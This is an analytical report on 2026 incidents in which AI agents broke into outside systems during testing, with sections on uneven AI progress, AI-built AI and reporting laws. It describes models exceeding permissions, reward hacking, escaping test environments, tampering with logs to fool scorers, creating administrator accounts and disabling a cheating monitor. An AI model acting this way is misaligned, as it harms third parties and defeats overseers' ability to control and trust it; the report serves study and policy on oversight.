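Both companies suspect that their own training contributed. When reward hacking succeeds on a practice task, the reward makes the model more likely to cheat next time. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that had to recreate software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full reward. OpenAI also found that the research model behind the Hugging Face attack cheated more often as its training went on, and made more attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems.

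Anthropic ran an experiment on this. Researchers took an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and trained it on 80 real practice tasks (or "environments") that the company had identified as open to cheating. They left out the alignment training and monitoring that it normally uses. By the end, the model cheated in 40% of its attempts. They then put it in simulations, some of them based on the summer's incidents, with another AI model producing the responses of the computers it was attacking. MINT gives the results:

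| Situation | What the model did | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation based on the Hugging Face attack | Escaped its test environment | 11% |
| Same simulation | Attacked Anthropic's simulated systems | 8% |
| Simulation based on the UK institute's test | Went beyond what it was permitted to do | 36% |
| Harmful requests, with the scoring program visible | Complied | 29%, against 0.7% before the training |
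| Full control of its own computer | Shut down a program that watched for cheating | 68% |

MINT reports no attacks in the Hugging Face simulations by three ordinary models, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 exceeded its permissions in 10% of runs based on the UK test, each time after reasoning that the target was fictional.

So practice at cheating on tasks can make a model more likely to do harm in other settings. The size of the effect in ordinary training is much less certain. Anthropic itself calls the experiment pessimistic, and the model had only flawed tasks to learn from and none of the usual corrective training. The simulations may also have been easy to recognise. In the UK-based simulation, the model concluded in only 2% of runs that the target was real.

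Additional alignment training brought the measured rates of attacks, harmful answers and tampering down to zero, which suggests that developers can repair this kind of damage. But before the repair, the model had scored about the same on the standard alignment tests as the version it started from, so someone who relied on those tests wouldn't have detected the damage.

Flawed tasks are also common. When Anthropic froze its training tasks for a month in spring 2026 to check them, it found problems with more than 10% of them. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

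### Whether Hugging Face was the first

Toner described the Hugging Face hack as the first attack that AI had both conceived and carried out. At the time, *Fortune* called it the first significant autonomous AI hack, and OpenAI called it "unprecedented", according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026).

The best-known earlier cases don't contradict Toner. When OpenAI's o1 broke out of a hacking exercise in 2024, it stayed on the testers' computers and was trying to get a file they had told it to retrieve. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations, but people had chosen the targets.

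Cases that came to light later are harder to dismiss. Opus 4.7's attack in April is a doubtful counterexample, because the model mistook the company for its assigned target. But in January, Opus 4.6 broke into organisations that nobody had asked it to attack. OpenAI's agents had also used other people's Hugging Face passwords in May, on a much smaller scale. Toner's claim now looks wrong, but it was reasonable on the public evidence, since even Anthropic didn't know about the January case until August.

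OpenAI now claims only that this was the first known case of a *group* of agents attacking without authorisation. That still holds, because the agents in each of Anthropic's incidents worked alone. The correction also makes the story more worrying, because the real first unauthorised attack went unnoticed for months.

### Limited and lasting loss of control

None of these incidents was a lasting loss of control. Every run has ended, and there was always a clear way to stop it. Nothing reported suggests the damage came near $1.4 billion, the level at which Stix and colleagues start to use the term "loss of control."

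The OpenAI incident was a limited loss of control, and the best evidence comes from inside the company. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over its package server. It rebuilt the server, blocked the route they had used and restarted the tests, but agents were back on the internet within about a day. On 19 July, more than five hours passed between the first alert and the order to stop the tests, during which the agents gained control of a whole cluster of OpenAI's computers. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. On 29 July, the company found and shut down one last version of the research model's family.

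Anthropic's incidents fit the definition less well. The models acted against the company's wishes for 10 to 34 hours at a time, but nobody tried to stop them because nobody knew what was happening. An engineer who was watching could easily have ended any of the runs, so the incidents are better described as failures of detection. That distinction probably wouldn't reassure the security firm whose database Mythos 5 entered.

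| Incident | Limited loss of control? | Lasting? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, June–July | Yes. They regained internet access after OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | Doubtful. The runs ended before anyone knew | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Doubtful for the same reason, though the malicious program was beyond Anthropic's reach until the library removed it | No |
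| Anthropic's research model | Doubtful. It stopped by itself | No |

### Three readings of the same events

Toner takes the hack as evidence that developers can't reliably steer their systems, and the investigations have helped her case on that point. Many of OpenAI's agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and Mythos 5 kept going when Anthropic strengthened the evidence that its targets were real. These findings make it harder to believe than it was in July that the models had misunderstood their situation.

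Others see an ordinary security failure under artificial conditions. Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods of control would have prevented the hack, and much of OpenAI's account supports them. The company gave all the agents the same password to a shared server, missed several warnings and ran the test without its usual protections. When it later repeated the tests with the instructions and software its customers use, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents.

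This combination of conditions doesn't look so rare. More than a fifth of the tasks in ExploitGym have never been solved, and OpenAI admits that it can't make sure every training task works as intended. It trained its models to be persistent and to cooperate because those traits are useful. Customers don't use models with the protections turned off, but developers routinely do in research and testing. The conditions were therefore fairly normal for an AI company, which is where Toner wants governments to look.

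METR documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Most may well have been minor, but together they make it difficult to treat Hugging Face as a freak event. After Anthropic's first disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two announcements in nine days don't establish a pattern across the industry. That was sensible at the time, though METR had documented the 44 cases by then or did so soon afterwards.

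People who expect much worse see the incidents as a preview. One of the three investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the hack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Nate Soares similarly thinks the failures of weak systems will teach people too little about systems strong enough to take over. On this reading, the summer was survivable because the agents were clumsy. They wrote down their plans, flooded a server until it crashed and left their tools behind, all mistakes that a more capable group might avoid.

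The facts support part of this. The agents had started to falsify records, and together they achieved things that the investigators doubt even a long-running agent could have managed alone. Some gave up their own chance of success to help the group, which is hard to explain as simple pursuit of a score. But they were still working on the tests they had been given. Neither company found a model pursuing some larger aim of its own, and Anthropic's deliberately corrupted model showed no sign of self-preservation. For a lasting loss of control, models would have to become much better at hiding from people and more inclined to do it. They will probably get better at hiding as they improve, but the incidents provide little evidence about whether they will become more inclined to hide.

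The security explanation and Toner's are compatible. Better security would have prevented these break-ins, and the agents should not have been attempting them. The events of 5 to 8 July weaken the stronger claim that such incidents will stop once companies take ordinary precautions, because OpenAI took some ordinary precautions then and they failed almost immediately.

### Evidence that would separate the readings

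The most useful experiment would be to give the same models only tasks that can be solved, with the filters still off. If the attacks disappeared, broken tasks would be the main cause, and companies could fix most of the problem by checking their tests more carefully. If the agents still looked for shortcuts when solving a task honestly was possible but slow, the cause would be a more basic problem with their training. Only OpenAI can run this experiment on the research model it has locked away.

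Comparing successive models would help too. In Anthropic's imitation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did similar things in about 30%. A continued fall would count against the idea that the summer's incidents were a preview of worse ones. But in every run where the newer models did these things, they first stated that the environment was simulated, which it was. Researchers would need tests that models can't tell from reality, and it's hard to build such tests safely.

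Evidence about concealment would matter most. So far the agents have mainly tried to fool scoring programs. If investigators found agents systematically hiding their activities from people, or keeping their plans out of their written reasoning, there would be a much stronger case for seeing the incidents as a preview of losing control, and for drastic measures. Finding no concealment would be reassuring only if the search was good enough to detect it. Companies could test this by planting transcripts of known break-ins among ordinary ones and counting how many their reviewers catch. Anthropic's first search missed a whole set of transcripts, and the January incident came to light only because the company was preparing to share records with outsiders.

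METR has since agreed with Anthropic to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR's researchers can see transcripts from outside the periods in question and talk to staff about confidential matters. At OpenAI, they weren't asked to find out whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. Their wider access at Anthropic gives them a better chance of answering that question.

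## How fast and how evenly AI capabilities are growing

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over another company's servers, but they spent days looking for ways past a scoring check that OpenAI had never installed. Because AI capabilities are jagged, tasks that seem equally hard to people can be easy for AI or beyond its reach. Toner expects this jaggedness to last, in which case AI won't overtake people at any single moment. Others think the gaps will close quickly once AI can do most of the work of improving AI.

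### Why AI may stay uneven

Toner began *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk she gave in Berkeley in October 2025, with examples that she found confusing. The best models of 2024 answered about half the questions on a test of PhD-level knowledge but struggled to count how many times two lines crossed in a picture. Anthropic put Claude in charge of a small office shop, where it chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers. But it did not pursue an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes at a loss, and told a customer it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer and a red tie.

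Newer models probably no longer have some of these failures, but Toner's argument is about their causes. One cause is that computers can check the answers to some tasks but not others. Developers can run a program to see whether it works, so they can give a model huge numbers of coding problems and reward it for getting them right. Planning a child's summer doesn't take great intellect, but parents have to juggle camps, dates, reviews and friends, and nobody has a program that can score the result.

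AI's usefulness also depends on how easily people can give it the context for a task. A programmer can paste a codebase straight into a model because it's all text. Toner contrasted this with managing CSET's finances, where her colleague has to use several awkward university portals, recognise which guidance is out of date, and know whom to call for an exception.

AI is also less dependable where someone is trying to make it fail. A scientist using a model for research doesn't have to worry about anyone tricking it, but an army does.

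Physical work is even harder for AI, and it's often hard to separate from cognitive work. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his experiments and rebuilds them when they don't quite work. An experienced colleague could advise him by video call, so the advice counts as purely cognitive work under the usual definition. Toner doubts that an AI without decades of tinkering could give that advice well. One reader commented that teaching an electronics lab over Zoom during the pandemic was "damn near impossible".

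Some of these obstacles will last longer than others. An agent that can open the university's portals and email its staff needs less help with context than a chatbot does, and AI judges can grade some work that a simple program can't. Toner accepts that AI may eventually beat people at most or all tasks, but she thinks the order in which it does so, and the time in between, will matter a great deal.

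### No single moment of overtaking

Toner mainly criticized a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school student and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. A model that can answer PhD-level questions but can't count crossing lines doesn't fit sensibly anywhere on that scale.

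She drew her alternative from chemical engineering. When hot and cold fluid mix in a box, the temperature eventually evens out. Before then, the fluid forms swirls and hot spots, and the molecules in them are far from the average temperature. Similarly, the order in which AI masters different kinds of work will affect who gains power, who loses out, and who is in a position to respond.

For employers, this makes the "drop-in remote worker", meaning an AI that could take over any remote job without the company having to change anything, a poor guide to the future. Toner thinks AI may transform workplaces long before such a system exists, and that the advantage will go to organisations, many of them new, that can reorganise around what AI does well. She also expects people and AI to keep working together for quite a while, with people compensating for AI's weaknesses.

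Jaggedness also affects how people should prepare for the risks. If AI were improving evenly, it might make sense to wait for better models before using them for safety research or defence against cyberattacks. If progress is uneven, AI could lag in those areas, so Toner wants people to develop those uses now.

Toner prefers to ask how soon things will get "crazy" rather than when AGI will arrive. "Crazy" is vague, but her question avoids a problem for legislators. A law that took effect when a company achieved AGI would not cover a system that was superhuman at hacking but very bad at running a shop. Rules tied to particular abilities, or to how a company uses a model, would work better.

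### Whether gains in mathematics and coding spread

*2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Toner's newsletter post from April 2025, explains why models were improving so quickly at mathematics and coding. Developers give a model a problem and let it write out its reasoning. If the answer is right, they adjust the model to make similar reasoning more likely. When a computer checks the answers, the main limit on this training is computing power.

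How easily an answer can be checked matters more than whether it is definite. A chemical reaction either produces a certain substance or doesn't, but finding out takes a laboratory. Many different poems can follow the same strict rules, and a program can check whether each one does. Automatic checking can also help after training, because a model can make many attempts at a problem and keep the best. OpenAI's o3 made 1,024 attempts at each problem on ARC-AGI, a famously difficult test, and scored 88%.

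Toner asked where else developers could grade answers automatically, and how far skill in those areas would carry over to others. For AI to keep advancing rapidly, developers would need to find more such areas, or skill would need to carry over well. She guessed that developers would find ways to grade a few more areas automatically, and that enough skill would then carry over for models to learn many other tasks from small, hand-picked sets of examples.

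She also expected AI to surpass people by the widest margin where a computer can check the answers, and this has happened in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson's blog post "The Mathocalypse" describes this and other results from the same release. In December, an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported. Both results came with versions that proof-checking software could verify.

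AI had also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra by July. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force. This kind of training rewards answers that are hard to find but easy to check.

It's harder to tell how far the gains have spread. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, a 2026 conference talk, reports rapid gains in mathematics and code but limited progress in planning research and making strategic decisions, where feedback is weak or slow. Scale AI sells training data and evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in finding such gaps. But its account fits Toner's explanation, and the company also helped create one of the best tests of whether AI is improving at other kinds of work.

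### What the Remote Labor Index measures

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video games and data analysis. Most came from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. Each project includes instructions, files and a professional's finished work. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and charged a median of $200. A few projects took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

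An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the professional. Trained evaluators then compare their work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least as good. The percentage of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. An animation with one serious flaw counts as a failure, even if a person could fix it in ten minutes.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the scores up to July 2026. The November score comes from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2. The last column shows the percentages as numbers of projects.

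| Published | Best result | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent in the original study | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

This is very fast progress, though some of it came from better *scaffolding* (the software that lets a model operate a computer) in the July tests. The best score is a poor guide to the typical frontier model. In November, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%, half of Fable 5.2's score.

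A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involved physical labour or dealing with other people, and those whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They did so for practical reasons, but Toner expects much the same kinds of work to be hardest for AI. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't show that AI could replace whole professions.

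Researchers have fewer ways to measure how well AI does messier work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes odd experiments, including a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The episode lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

The index includes a lot of design, audio and video work, so it shows that gains have reached well beyond mathematics and code. It can't show whether skills spilled over from coding or developers trained their models on each kind of work separately. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes a supply chain of companies building practice environments that teach AI models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. Patel notes that building these environments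 would be pointless if AI models were about to start learning on the job as people do.

Toner's guess fits the rise from 2.5% to 41.3%, but extensive narrow training could also explain it. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could test models on kinds of freelance work that no developer had trained them on. They would need to know what was in the training data, but companies seldom disclose this.

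### When AI helps to build AI

If AI took over AI research, developers might fill in the remaining gaps quickly. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop that CSET held on this possibility in July 2025. People with very different views took part. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, helped to write the report, and Toner and her colleagues thank Sayash Kapoor for contributing to the discussion.

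Staff at leading companies already relied on AI for much of their engineering. One machine-learning researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks, a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of an AI company had used internal tools to make about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone. But Toner and colleagues also cite a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

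In the feedback loop that worries people, better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research again. The mathematician I. J. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" in 1964. Toner and colleagues describe four ways the process could go:

| Scenario | What happens | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does more and more of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next | Less and less, until they barely understand the work |
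| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the research, but the improvements are too small to sustain the loop | Less, while progress levels off fairly early |
| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up some tasks, but the tasks it can't do hold back the rest | Stay closely involved |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do | Stay central, although progress may be very fast |

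If AI speeds up AI research, whether progress accelerates or slows down depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes 12 months to build, and each generation doubles the speed of research. If every generation takes the same amount of work, the next ones arrive after 6 months, 3 months and 6 weeks, and even an endless series would fit into two years in total. If each generation takes twice as much work as the last, each one takes 12 months. If each takes three times as much, the next two take 18 and then 27 months.

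Amdahl's law comes from computer science, and describes how the slow parts of a process limit the whole:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Here *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster it does that share. If AI does 80% of the work 100 times as fast, a 100-day project takes 20.8 days, so research goes 4.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI couldn't make research more than five times as fast, because people would still need 20 days for their part. The law limits an explosion only if AI remains unable to do that part.

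The remaining work might include choosing research directions, or running experiments that need more chips than the company has. Nobody knows how long such bottlenecks will last, and workshop participants found that new evidence may not settle the question. They discussed AI's trouble with operating a mouse and keyboard, which sceptics could take as a sign of limited general intelligence. Optimists could reply that the models only needed better software, and that their scores would jump once they had it. Similarly, if AI takes over more research tasks each year, one person could conclude that full automation is approaching, while another could think that AI is using up the easy tasks and that progress will stall.

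The evidence is still useful, but its limits mean that people should say in advance what would change their minds. Toner and colleagues propose several kinds of indicator.

| Evidence | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General abilities | How long a task AI can complete, how well it handles messy work, whether it can learn as it goes | Doesn't measure AI research directly |
| Tests of research skill | Writing software, running experiments, proposing ideas, setting strategy | The tests are unlike real research, and the authors knew of none for ideas or strategy |
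| What happens inside companies | The size of the tasks that staff hand to AI, how fast training methods improve, the gap between internal and released models | Companies keep much of it secret, and it may come too late |

Evidence from inside companies is probably the most valuable because it concerns actual research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests also tracking how researchers divide their time, how much of the research budget goes on computing instead of staff, and how often AI systems subvert the people overseeing them. If researchers spent less time on each project but kept finding new kinds of work that only they could do, that would be evidence for the expanding pie. If they had less and less to do while training methods improved faster and faster, an explosion would look much more likely.

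### Google DeepMind's two accounts

The workshop participants agreed that an explosion in AI capabilities was possible and worth preparing for, but disagreed about how likely it was. Toner and colleagues wrote that many people outside the industry had hardly heard of the idea. By August 2026, TIME was covering the race to automate AI research, with comments from Toner, according to CSET's *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026).

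"Pacing the Frontier", a letter from many people inside the frontier AI companies, says those companies are close to fully automating AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP) found empirical support for rapid progress toward full automation, but treated how much AI progress would then speed up as a separate question.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the research, but people remained involved. Decrypt's article "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and greater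 investment by the company.

Amdahl's law helps explain how AI can write most of the code without speeding up progress much. If the 12% of code changes that people don't steer took no time, and everything else took as long as before, coding would go only about 14% faster. The true gain is probably larger, since AI also helps with the changes people do steer, but writing code is only part of AI research.

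In a late November interview, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), which reports the interview, describes the process as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve its successors.

Both accounts could be true. If each advance in AI is harder than the last, a lab might depend heavily on AI just to keep progress steady, so AI would be a major factor in the progress without speeding it up. AI could also help a company release models more often, with a smaller improvement each time. Or the lab may have started to benefit more from AI in the weeks between the report and the interview.

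The October finding deserves more weight, because Google tied it to specific measurements, while "a major factor" could mean almost anything. Each account was also convenient, since a safety report that finds little acceleration makes a model easier to release, and an interview about self-improvement makes the lab sound formidable. But the finding doesn't rule out an explosion, because in the CSET scenario AI at first speeds up research by perhaps 20%, and the dramatic gains come later. People who expect a fizzle would predict a steady line in October 2026, but an explosion might look roughly the same near its start.

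Google could clear up much of this by estimating how long its latest improvements would have taken without AI. It could also report whether the computing needed to reach a given level of performance is falling faster than before. If that rate held steady over several more generations while people's share of the work fell sharply, it would be strong evidence against an explosion.

### What each position needs to be true

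MIRI's argument that humanity gets only one try is strongest if an intelligence explosion is coming. Carlsmith replied that researchers can learn from failures that don't kill everyone. But learning takes time, and in an explosion a lab could go from embarrassing failures to a system capable of taking over before anyone understood what had gone wrong. If bottlenecks prevent an explosion, researchers will have longer to learn, and a halt lasting decades becomes harder to justify.

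Slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't hold back research inside AI companies, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the bottlenecks lasting. CSET adapted its diagrams of the Amdahl's law and expanding pie scenarios from a post by Kapoor. People stay involved in both scenarios.

Developers who plan to have AI do their safety research need its uneven progress to favour that research, and there is reason to doubt that it will. A computer can easily check whether a new training method raises a model's scores, but nobody has a comparable check for whether the model can be trusted. So if Toner is right about why AI is uneven, we should expect it to speed up capabilities work before alignment work. Developers would then have more powerful systems without being any better at steering them. AI safety work may include enough coding and routine experiments to keep up, but companies should be able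 to show that it is keeping up.

Toner's case for watching what happens inside AI companies holds up in all four scenarios, and is strongest in an explosion because that could happen almost entirely in secret. Her case against tight central control is more vulnerable because it depends on other companies soon matching the leaders' capabilities. Toner and colleagues acknowledge that compounding gains could widen the gap between a company's internal models and open models that anyone can download. Defenders might then have longer to prepare, and restricting who could have the most powerful AI would be less futile, but concentrated power would be a greater danger.

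### Danger before general ability

A system can do serious damage without being good at most things. When Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network in April 2026, no published score on the Remote Labor Index was above 4.17%. The best score was 15.8% in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. These scores come from different models than the ones that did the hacking, so the comparison is rough. But it would have been too late to start worrying about AI hacking only once AI was competent at ordinary office work.

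Hacking suits AI for the reasons Toner gives. Software is text, and an attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked. Even her point about adversaries favours the attacker, because an attacker's AI can fail a thousand times and still succeed by getting past the defender's AI once.

A limited loss of control therefore requires only a few strong abilities in dangerous areas, but a lasting one would probably require more. An escaped system would have to keep finding computers to run on, avoid the people searching for it, and recover when something broke unexpectedly. Much of that work is messy, and the system's weaknesses would give people chances to catch it.

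Those weaknesses are less reassuring than they seem, because people could make up for them. Toner expects workers to cover for AI's gaps in ordinary jobs. Someone might do the same for an escaped system for money, out of conviction, or without realising that the instructions came from an AI.

The most worrying possibility is a system that is exceptionally good at AI research, since it might be able to fix its own weaknesses. Participants in CSET's workshop disagreed about whether an AI that could do AI research would also be good at many other things. Some found it obvious that it would. Others thought it would still need large amounts of data from each new field, or long periods of trial and error. An AI can run thousands of computer experiments overnight, but it can't hurry a chemical reaction or a factory's production run. If the second group is right, the largest effects on the world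 would come some time after AI research is automated, and governments might have time to respond.

How long the delay lasts depends partly on *sample efficiency*, or how much a system can learn from a few examples. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring whether sample efficiency improves as AI takes over more of the research. A sharp improvement would be a warning that the remaining gaps could close quickly, and it would probably appear first in models that only their developers can test.

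## Whether outside oversight of AI companies could work

The safety tests that the White House began requiring in 2026 apply only before a model's release. In her July article for *Fortune*, *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) said this left "an enormous blind spot", because companies also use their most advanced models internally. The hack supports her point, since a pre-release test would never have reached a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release.

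### What Toner wants governments to do

Toner compares AI companies to banks, chemical plants and laboratories that handle deadly pathogens. Governments oversee what happens inside those places as well as what comes out of them. Her first step for AI is modest: take the tests that companies already run before a release and run them regularly, perhaps every quarter, on the best models a company has internally. Later, governments could adapt three practices from other industries:

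- *Incident reporting*, so that the lessons of a failure don't stay inside one organisation.
- *Resident examiners*, the teams of regulators who work inside the offices of major banks.
- *Graded containment*. Biology laboratories work at one of four safety levels, with stricter protection for more dangerous organisms. An AI version would match a company's precautions to what its model can do.

The article doesn't specify who would run the quarterly tests or what would happen if a model did badly. Those details matter because OpenAI was already running a demanding hacking test on its best internal model when the attack began, and outsiders learn nothing from such tests if only the company sees the results.

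Toner's 2024 Senate testimony fills some of the gaps. She asked the Senate to make developers of high-stakes AI disclose their safety tests and incidents. She also wanted them to disclose their internal deployments, nearly two years before the hack. A federal authority would license auditors, who could check a company's confidential information without publishing it. She recommended protection for whistleblowers whose concerns existing law doesn't cover, money for research on measuring AI, easier government hiring of technical staff, and clearer liability. She said Congress should also prepare stronger oversight that it could introduce quickly if AI advanced quickly.

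In May 2025 Toner told a House subcommittee that the government had a critical national security interest in "understanding and monitoring" what leading AI companies were building, according to her written testimony, published by CSET. In the House transcript, she distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Companies can disclose information to the public, disclose it only to the government (about a model's hacking abilities, for instance), or let independent third parties check their claims. She no longer pressed for disclosure of training data, which had been on her Senate list. She answered "No, most likely not" when a congressman asked whether companies should be required to cooperate with government testers.

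By July 2026 Toner was writing that internal use "should not be invisible to outside oversight". Voluntary tests can't guarantee such oversight, since a company with something to hide can decline them. Her newer position therefore seems to need some legal force, although she doesn't say how much in the article.

### Whether any law required OpenAI to report the hack

Toner also wrote that no current policy on frontier models would have required anyone to tell the public, or even a government, about the hack. The obvious law to check this claim against is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and imposes its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

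SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and the hack injured nobody. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. The deception must happen outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior" and show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

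The exclusion in California's AI law covers tests designed to bring out deception, but OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026) make a similar point in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, though in July they thought it unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI at all. The evidence of deception is stronger now, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents had tried to tamper with logs to fool the scorer.

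The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material chance that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena think the hack fell far short of that, though someone could reply that a model able to break into Hugging Face unaided might also break into a hospital. In practice, Toner was right about California. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, and Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

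Toner was less accurate in saying that policy ignored internal use. SB 53 makes large developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. They must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. That is close to Toner's timetable, but the law doesn't prescribe a test. Arnold and Llerena warn that if companies must report only the assessments they have done, they have a reason to skip them or do them badly. Toner's quarterly tests would set the minimum that the law lacks.

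New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law. The version that the governor first signed, archived by AGORA as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), was broader. It covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request, and the critical failure of a developer's controls. Officials would still have had to decide whether the hack was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody would have needed to prove deception. That version would have taken effect in March 2026, before the hack, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, compared with $1 million now.

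California's legislators narrowed their bill too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes late amendments that limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause harm. The committee says an earlier draft would also have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. Illinois has since gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to do so. The gap that Toner identified was therefore partly a political choice, since legislators had considered broader rules.

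Europe's rules come closer to contradicting her. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents has applied since August 2025, although the European Commission could not enforce it until August 2026. The Act defines serious incidents by their results, and the damage to Hugging Face would be hard to count as one. But the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, also lists serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents to report. It gives a company five days to make a first report after learning that its model was involved, so the deadline in this case would have been 25 July.

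The Act also exempts research and testing on models that aren't yet on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exempts the tests. The exemption fits the research model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already a public product. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly within the month. Toner's statement was about right for the United States but too sweeping for Europe, where the question is still open.

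OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement. But voluntary disclosure has gaps. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier incident that the company had not made public, in which agents hijacked a German website. A report under SB 53 would not have informed the public either, because the law keeps these reports out of public records. California will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

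### Three rules applied to the July attack

If a broader definition had covered what OpenAI's agents did, the effect of a reporting rule would have depended on when the reporting period began. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, gives them 72 hours from either determining that an incident has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. For OpenAI, there were at least four moments when either period could have begun.

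| What OpenAI knew | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline | What a report could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May, a team sees agents going online without permission | 29 May | 10 June | Officials would have had at least a month to ask questions before the break-in |
| 27 June, staff trace a security alert to the hacking test | 30 June | 12 July | The faster report would have come a week before the tests resumed, the slower one during the break-in |
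| 5 July, staff discover that agents have taken over the package server | 8 July | 20 July | The faster report would have come three days before the break-in, the slower one a week after it ended |
| 20 July, OpenAI learns that its models attacked Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August | Very little, since OpenAI told the public on 21 July |

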